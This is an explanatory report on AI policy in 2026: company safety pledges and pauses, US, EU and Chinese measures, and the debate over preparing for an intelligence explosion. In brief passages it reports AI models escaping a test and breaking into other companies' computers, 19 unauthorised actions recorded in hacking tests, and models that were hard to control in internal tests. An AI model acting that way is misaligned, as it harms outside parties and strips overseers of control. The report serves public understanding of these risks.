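Astra also tested whether OpenAI would keep a pledge in its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The company had promised to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it could build better controls. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. The same day, OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly soon, but would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

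Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. Katja Grace recommended that people say in advance what would make them act, so that they notice if they later move the threshold. OpenAI did act, and the new rules may be stricter. But the company was revising its promise just as keeping it began to require sacrifices, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it kept its word.

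Anthropic took a different view in August, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is part of what would count against Yudkowsky's claim about fire alarms, since one company made a sacrifice as a precaution and its main rival felt obliged to explain why it had not. But the precaution did not spread across the industry within weeks, and no government required it.

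In late September OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model.

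### Fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and announced two measures (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

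The second measure imposes only a short wait, but unlike most of the other company measures, it acts directly on recursive self-improvement. It sets a minimum for what Toby Ord calls the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. If a trip takes Anthropic 12 weeks and the wait adds two full weeks, the trip becomes about 17 per cent longer. If AI later cuts the trip to two weeks, the same wait doubles it. However fast the research became, Anthropic could not complete more than 26 generations a year.

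The rule would therefore slow an explosion most when people most needed the time. But it limits only the number of steps, so each model could still be far more capable than the last. It also applies only to Anthropic, which is free to drop it if a rival catches up.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that society should restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They called it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. The two positions are compatible as long as somebody can measure when the limit is near and has the power to enforce it.

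### What the staff believe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates, who said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

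Several employees told her that their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This seems to conflict with a researcher's remark to Fortune (2026) in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He may have meant senior scientists, who don't necessarily run the business. Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what most of about 16,000 employees think, but they show that the doubts extend beyond a few people who have resigned.

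OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility begins in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Employees are also debating whether the companies should stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would do little about an intelligence explosion. It could even make one harder to see, because the models would keep doing AI research where only the company could watch them. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

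In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased model, "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### Self-interest and competition law

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that AI companies' warnings also serve their own interests. Calling a product dangerously powerful advertises its power, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than large ones.

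Companies' positions in late July fit this suspicion fairly well. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everybody, organised a letter in favour of models that anyone can download. Anthropic, which doesn't release its models for download, wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese developers of open models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented wide access to powerful AI as protection against control by a few companies and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that backed Nvidia's letter, though four days later OpenAI staff were signing the other letter.

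A self-interested warning can still be true, as DuPont showed when it supported limits on CFCs while hoping to sell the replacements. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. Anthropic loses nothing by calling for controls on Chinese rivals, but a six-week delay to its next model gives those rivals time to catch up. OpenAI left its largest planned training run on hold when both companies were preparing to go public. These sacrifices were small compared with the sums involved, but the companies would have had little reason to make them if their warnings were only advertising.

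Companies that sincerely want to slow down also face a legal obstacle if they try to do it together. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit supply, and a pact to release better models more slowly could look like one. Geoff Penington, one of the OpenAI employees who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted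 for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Unlike AI companies, the biologists who agreed to stop their experiments in 1974 had no customers who could sue them over the agreement. Government rules would largely avoid this problem, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with each other. This gives even a sincere company a practical reason to ask Washington for rules.

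### What Washington has done

President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary programme in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies can supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Officials also got OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains why some people regard the result as licensing in practice.

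The government can evidently move fast when it already has the legal power to act. It took two of the world's most advanced models off the market without a new law, whereas the EU needed more than three years to pass the AI Act. But nobody outside the government knew the rules. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that investors and executives wanted regulation, but through clear standards rather than case-by-case decisions about access.

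None of this was designed to slow automated research. The early-access programme applies to models planned for release, so it might not cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which is used only inside the company.

American officials have few other ways to find out how far automation has gone. The Institute for Progress says companies have to disclose almost nothing about how much of their research AI does, how often people check it, or how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Laws in California and New York require companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally, but not to report specifically on automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's break-in.

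The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's testing centre for AI. The institute wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and recommends a staff of 184. Because more money alone would not solve the problem of secrecy, it also wants CAISI to place its own staff inside the companies and to report directly to a senior official. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has suggested funding of between $50 million and $100 million, so the amount seems unlikely to divide the parties.

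### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would give the government more information. Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, companies would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. This would improve on the state laws, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and in the July incident the victim noticed before the company did.

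The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, comes closest to addressing an intelligence explosion. It would require companies to report any internal model that shows it can greatly speed up or automate AI research. But it refers to what a model does "when unprompted". Employees usually prompt AI systems to do research, so a company could argue that most of its automation does not count.

A third bill would protect employees who report dangers from AI. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and it was still on the Institute for Progress's list of pending bills fifteen months later. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a much blunter measure, a moratorium on AI data centres. The institute regards such a ban as an example of what a badly prepared government might do under public pressure, since it would also remove computing power that people could use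 to make AI safer.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

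Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary orders, which is how some people saw the orders Anthropic received in June. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for an intelligence explosion. The government would need proof that the danger was close, and might not get it until there was little time left to act.

### Europe, Britain, China and the United Nations

The EU has the most developed law on AI, and its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models mentions automated AI research. Companies that sign the code should consider a model's ability to do this research when they assess how it could cause serious harm. The code has had some influence in the United States, where OpenAI published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit both the EU code and California's law. But assessing a risk does not itself limit the speed of research, and the most advanced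 companies do most of their AI research in the United States.

Britain has mainly contributed expertise. Its AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while testing their hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports. Such testing is useful to other governments too, but the institute is not a regulator and has no power to stop a training run in California.

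In 2025, the Chinese government discussed the danger of losing control of AI, a broader subject than automated research, in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thinks an agreement to slow down could begin with only the United States and China. The two governments already have a dialogue on AI, and the Institute for Progress recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways for each country to check on the other. The institute also wants Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States a larger lead and more time. China may well see tighter controls as a reason to distrust the joint work.

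In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue between governments, both covering AI in general. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged countries in September to put "cast-iron guarantees" of safety in place before it was too late, but he has no authority to impose them.

### Measures taken and measures recommended

A government that decided to slow automated research would need to see what was happening, have a way to slow it and know what to do in an emergency. The table compares what existed by early December 2026 with what the Institute for Progress and the September paper by Chan and colleagues recommend.

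| | Taken | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Voluntary early access to models before release; state laws on published safety frameworks; figures that companies choose to share | Data on how much research AI does; incident reports on internal models; CAISI staff and independent auditors inside companies |
| Means to slow down | Export controls on two models in June; companies' own pauses and delays; Anthropic's 14-day wait | Thresholds that move chips and staff to safer work; limits on the speed of capability gains; ways to verify that companies and countries comply |
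| Emergency plans | A few published company plans; OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Government guidelines for very rapid progress; exercises that simulate an explosion; agreed ways for data centres to pause research |

Emergency plans look weakest. Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies on their published plans for containing an escaped model. OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described how. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan, according to ZURB. Some companies may have better plans that they keep private. A lawyer said one reason to do so is that a company could face a claim for deceptive marketing if it publishes a very specific promise and then breaks it.

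Most of the means now in use to slow AI development depend on companies choosing to keep using them. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. The Institute for Progress thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce limits on American companies today. An international agreement would be harder to enforce, because each country would gain by cheating and would want proof that the others were not cheating. The institute proposes test facilities for monitoring hardware, prizes for new methods, and one data centre built so that outsiders can check everything that happens in it.

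Safety practices have to be designed, built and tested, so they can't be improvised once an intelligence explosion has started. Joshua Clymer and his colleagues judged that most need more than two years of preparation. If that's right, most practices that companies started preparing in December 2026 would be ready in December 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nine months earlier.

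## Is it worth preparing now, or is the attention misplaced?

Governments have to decide how much to do about an intelligence explosion before anyone knows whether one is coming. Some people want them to start on a long list of preparations now. Others expect any detailed plan to be wrong and would rather keep options open. Critics think intelligence explosion scenarios already get too much attention, some of it taken from the harm that AI is doing today.

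### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

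In an intelligence explosion, technology would speed up, but people would still think, sleep and hold elections at the usual speed. A good comparison may be a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The case for expecting such a decade rests on how much research AI could do. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year companies can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability as the year before, because running costs fall tenfold and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold. This growth hardly matters while AI does a tiny share of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people do, total research effort starts growing at nearly AI's rate.

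"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, after allowing for ideas that get harder to find and researchers who duplicate each other's work. In its conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold over the decade. The paper then raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, because laboratories and clinical trials can't speed up as much as thinking can. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of about 1,000. Much of the argument therefore doesn't depend on a self-sustaining feedback loop in AI software, which the paper gives a roughly even chance.

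That huge surplus of thinking helps only where thinking can replace experiments. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how many AI systems work on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science need few experiments, and that fast progress there would raise the average. This year's proofs support their claim about mathematics. But most governments would worry much less about a century of progress in mathematics within a decade than about a century of progress in weapons, which have to be built and tested.

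MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that losing control of superintelligence is a serious danger, but they list many others, whereas many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on keeping control of it. One danger is drone weapons, since a small armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. An automated army would also free dictators from relying on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI systems ever deserved rights, giving each one a vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. And a country with a temporary lead in technology could claim resources in space and keep its advantage permanently, much as Russia kept the territory it conquered with better weapons.

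The list also includes opportunities. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

### What can wait for better advice

One objection to preparing now is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over, so the other problems won't matter, and that people can ask one with the right goals to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then.

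They argue that people should not leave a problem for later if any of these is true:

1. It will arrive before there is AI able to help with it.
2. It will arrive later, but a good chance to deal with it will disappear first.
3. Work now would make good AI advice available sooner, improve it, or let more people use it.

A power-sharing agreement between the United States and China is an example of something to settle early. While neither knows who will build superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of getting them all. Whoever builds it first will have no reason to share afterward.

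The chance of a deal could disappear even before then, as an invented example shows. Suppose each government values a share of the resources at its square root, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. If the United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything, it will accept any guaranteed share above 64 per cent (0.8²). If China thinks its own chance is 40 per cent, it will accept anything above 16 per cent (0.4²). At least one of them is too optimistic, but their minimum shares add up to only 80 per cent, which leaves room for a deal. If the United States later becomes 95 per cent sure of winning, its minimum rises to just over 90 per cent. Unless China has become less confident, the two minimums then add up to about 106 per cent, and no division of the resources would satisfy both.

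Settling the matter early would still be very hard, because nobody knows how to make such a promise binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could help enforce treaties, but AI capable of this may arrive only after it is obvious who will win.

Preparing for atomically precise manufacturing, an advanced form of nanotechnology, can mostly wait. The technology would build objects by placing molecules exactly, and might produce medicines, computer chips or new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to arrive late in the period of rapid progress, after AI that could help write the rules. A treaty drafted today might not fit the technology that is eventually built, and they don't identify any chance to act that will soon disappear. They would still like a few people to become experts, in case the technology affects more urgent problems.

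The test requires people to predict the order of events, though not their dates, and they could get the order wrong. If superintelligence designed a working nanotechnology factory in its first month, people might get the advice and face the danger at almost the same time. Good advice also wouldn't remove the other delays. A superintelligence could draft an excellent treaty in an afternoon, but nearly 200 governments would still have to decide whether to sign it.

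Some of the preparations that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest would take little effort. British and American civil servants who do sensitive work can't easily use the best AI models, so governments could change their purchasing and security rules now. People could also agree on a trigger that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, they might not notice a gradual change.

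That trigger would need a careful definition. By Anthropic's figures for August 2026, the company was about halfway to the trigger if AI must work with only high-level supervision, but well past it if AI only has to do large parts of a job under close direction.

Another of their suggestions, starting an explosion earlier, looks much riskier. They argue that this could slow its fastest phase, because developers would already have found more of the possible improvements. But it would also leave less time for every other preparation on their list.

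### Keeping options open

In 2026 the RAND Corporation, which has advised the American government since the early Cold War, published a strategy called "Freedom of Action" that tries to avoid betting on one future. The strategy depends on five things that nobody knows yet. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*.

| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
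|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous to be worth it? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and use advanced AI | Restrain it, or find other ways to protect civilisation |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Agree on limits | Limits require coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might act alone | Nobody can dictate terms to the rest |
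| Can governments suppress AI programmes? | Threats could deter dangerous development | Some can press ahead while others hold back |

RAND describes seven strategies that could suit different answers. The United States could try to dominate AI, develop it jointly with China, or prepare for it through voluntary commitments and testing. It could seek a verified worldwide halt, or stop its own development and destroy foreign programmes if necessary. If everything else failed, it could build isolated, self-sufficient settlements to keep some people alive and free. Finally, it could speed up development and trust competition to make AI safe. Clark, an executive at an AI company, thinks this last strategy best describes current American policy, which he compares to upgrading a car's engine and spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

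If the five answers were independent, a planner who was 70 per cent sure of each would have only about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of getting them all right. So RAND recommends measures that would be useful under several strategies. For example, a government that knows where the world's AI chips are and what they are doing could use this to verify that a halt is being observed, run a joint project or threaten a rival. RAND also calls for technology to verify agreements, officials who understand AI, and emergency plans.

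*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND publication, likewise recommends that American leaders keep as many long-term options as possible. Its strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. RAND has also rehearsed for severe economic disruption caused by AI in 26 games, described in *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026). Participants identified the abilities and ready-made plans that governments would need.

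The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is much more specific. It describes a future in which people delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on the nuclear stand-off. A plan this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, but it has separate supplements on secret AI projects and on verification, problems that are easy to overlook when the strategy is just to preserve options.

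The best argument for waiting is that people will know more later, and will have better AI to advise them. How much this helps depends on whether they can still act by then. Suppose a parliament must choose between two rules, one of which would prevent 100 units of harm and the other none, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing now prevents 50 units on average. If the answer will be clear in a year, but there is only a 40 per cent chance that parliament can still act in time, waiting prevents 40 on average. Suppose drafting both rules in advance has a downside equivalent to 10 units of harm, but raises the chance of acting in time to 80 per cent. The average net benefit is then 70 units (80 − 10), which is better than choosing now or waiting without drafting.

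These invented numbers illustrate why keeping options open takes work. Taiwan's command centre was useful against Covid-19 because officials had built it years earlier, without knowing which virus would come.

Some options will disappear even if nobody chooses to give them up. AI researchers can influence their employers by threatening to leave, but the threat will carry little weight once AI can do their jobs, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union before then. The chance to choose political leaders can also pass. If OpenAI gets its automated AI researcher by March 2028, Americans have already elected the president and Congress who will be in office then.

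Keeping one option open can also close another. Strict chip controls might preserve America's chance of a decisive lead, but they would make China less willing to join a shared project. RAND's stated aim is both American advantage and human survival, and a president may eventually have to choose between them.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor think much of this planning starts from the wrong picture of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people then have to reorganise their work around them.

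Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened, because owners first had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases doctors had already found.

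Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can count past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but neither method is available for AI, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

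Advocates of resilience want to prepare society to take a shock and keep working, rather than try to predict which disaster will happen. They recommend early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, stronger defences against hackers and more technical expertise in government. People worried about an intelligence explosion recommend many of the same measures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience part of national competition as well.

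The main conflict is over who should have powerful AI. Restricting it to a few companies would make it easier to watch, but would also give those companies more power and expose many users to the same flaws. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore opposes most such restrictions and favours competition, including models anyone can download.

Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay research inside AI companies, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into other companies' computers, which nobody had trusted them with. This counts against the essay's claims that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. AI systems also already equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that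 AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

They have since become more open to the possibility of an explosion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a speech to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it.

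In September, after Anthropic published its figures on automated research, Narayanan objected that people were reading too much into them. Handing tasks to AI does not automate a whole process, and automating the process may not speed up progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they still need programmers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential.

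Narayanan also argued that this human bottleneck keeps people in control, and that AI research done without people could remove it. Although he is a well-known critic of intelligence-explosion forecasts, he thought that fully autonomous self-improvement, the process that would cause such an explosion, was arguably a much better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

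In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a new research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still call resilience the most neglected defence. They also complain that many AI executives, and some of those executives' strongest critics, wrongly believe superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle.

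### If and then

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a broader criticism in *If and Then* (2007), when ethicists were debating what nanotechnology might do to human nature. He noticed that they often began with an "if" and went on as though it had already happened. For example, someone might say that if brain implants ever improve memory, only the rich will be able to afford them, and then ask how society should deal with the resulting inequality. This makes an implant that might never exist seem like an urgent problem. Nordmann thought that ethical concern was limited, and that people were directing it at imaginary technologies when real ones needed it.

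This habit can greatly exaggerate a risk. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research within some period, a 50 per cent chance that an explosion follows, and a 50 per cent chance that the explosion produces a terrible weapon before anyone can defend against it. The chance of all three is 12.5 per cent, so a writer who introduces each step with "if" but then treats the weapon as certain has exaggerated its probability eightfold.

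But a 12.5 per cent chance would still be a good reason to prepare, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Planning for a possible event is a mistake only when the planner treats it as certain or spends more than the risk justifies.

Some of the "ifs" are also more credible than those of 2007, because a leading company now has a target date for an automated AI researcher. Nordmann's criticism fits the most distant issues on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list much better, especially the question of who should own other star systems. On nanotechnology, his original subject, they reach a similar practical conclusion, that most of the work can wait.

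### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Nordmann's point about scarce attention has become a common complaint in debates about AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The paper adds that the fear of extinction comes largely from rich countries, and that poorer ones may face more pressing harms such as misinformation, which has already been a problem in Kenya.

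In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, to test whether the distraction happens. They published their hypotheses and methods beforehand so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various risks.

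In three experiments, American and British participants were much more worried about AI's immediate harms than about extinction, even after reading headlines about catastrophe. DIZH, a Swiss digital research initiative, reports that their concern about present harms stayed high. If the experiments were about the same size, roughly a thousand people saw each kind of headline in each one, enough that even a fairly small drop in concern, about an eighth of a standard deviation, would probably have shown up.

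The researchers weren't trying to defend warnings of extinction either. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes called such fears "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. The experiments showed that one worry did not push out another, but the article's title goes further by calling worries "complements", which implies that each strengthens the other.

The experiments also measured people's concern shortly after they read some headlines, whereas much of the complaint is about institutions. A voter can worry about both biased software and extinction, but a parliamentary committee with time for only one bill has to choose, as does a foundation with one grant to give. Surveys of the public can't settle that part of the complaint, but what governments did in 2026 offers little support for it. Most of their measures dealt with hacking and access to new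 models, and hardly any with an intelligence explosion.

Warnings of extinction may more often be ineffective than distracting. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, can't connect extinction with their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. The last problem would make an intelligence explosion especially hard to explain.

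Campaigners could respond by talking about jobs, but that might win support for the wrong policies. A law that protects lorry drivers from automation would not slow automated research inside an AI company.

### Facts, probabilities and priorities

People in these debates often treat one kind of question as another. The table groups the main disagreements by what could settle them.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | What could settle it |
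|---|---|---|
| Does talk of extinction make the public worry less about present harms? | Facts | Experiments, which so far show that it doesn't |
| Does it take legislators' time or research money from them? | Facts | Records of hearings, bills and grants |
| Does automating research tasks speed up AI progress as a whole? | Facts | Measurements inside AI companies |
| Would fully automated research set off an explosion? | Probabilities | Better evidence could narrow it, but perhaps only the event would settle it |
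| Will chances to act disappear before better advice arrives? | Probabilities | Partly the order in which AI gains new abilities |
| How much does a small chance of extinction matter beside certain harm today? | Priorities | No measurement |
| May a government restrict people because of a disputed forecast? | Priorities | No measurement |

Settling the facts would not end the argument. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change, but thinks they are asking the wrong question, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*'s.

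The disagreement about probabilities matters least for cheap measures. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, has a proposed budget of $84 million a year. If an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's annual output, a year's funding would pay for itself by reducing the chance of disaster by about one in 120,000. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that nobody knows whether the money would achieve even that, and that similar arithmetic would justify spending on almost any imaginable disaster. A better argument for the testing centre is that it would help against hackers and faulty products even if no intelligence explosion came.

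A long pause in AI development is harder to justify in this way. If an explosion was never coming, the pause would have delayed new medicines for little benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want to restrict AI answer that its developers are putting everyone else at risk without asking them. Yandell Henderson and Frank Howard had a similar argument in 1925 over who should bear the burden of proof on the safety of leaded petrol.

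The disagreement is especially clear over AI models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautious support for such models because they spread power and help defenders, but also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. A government can repeal a ban on releasing these models, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
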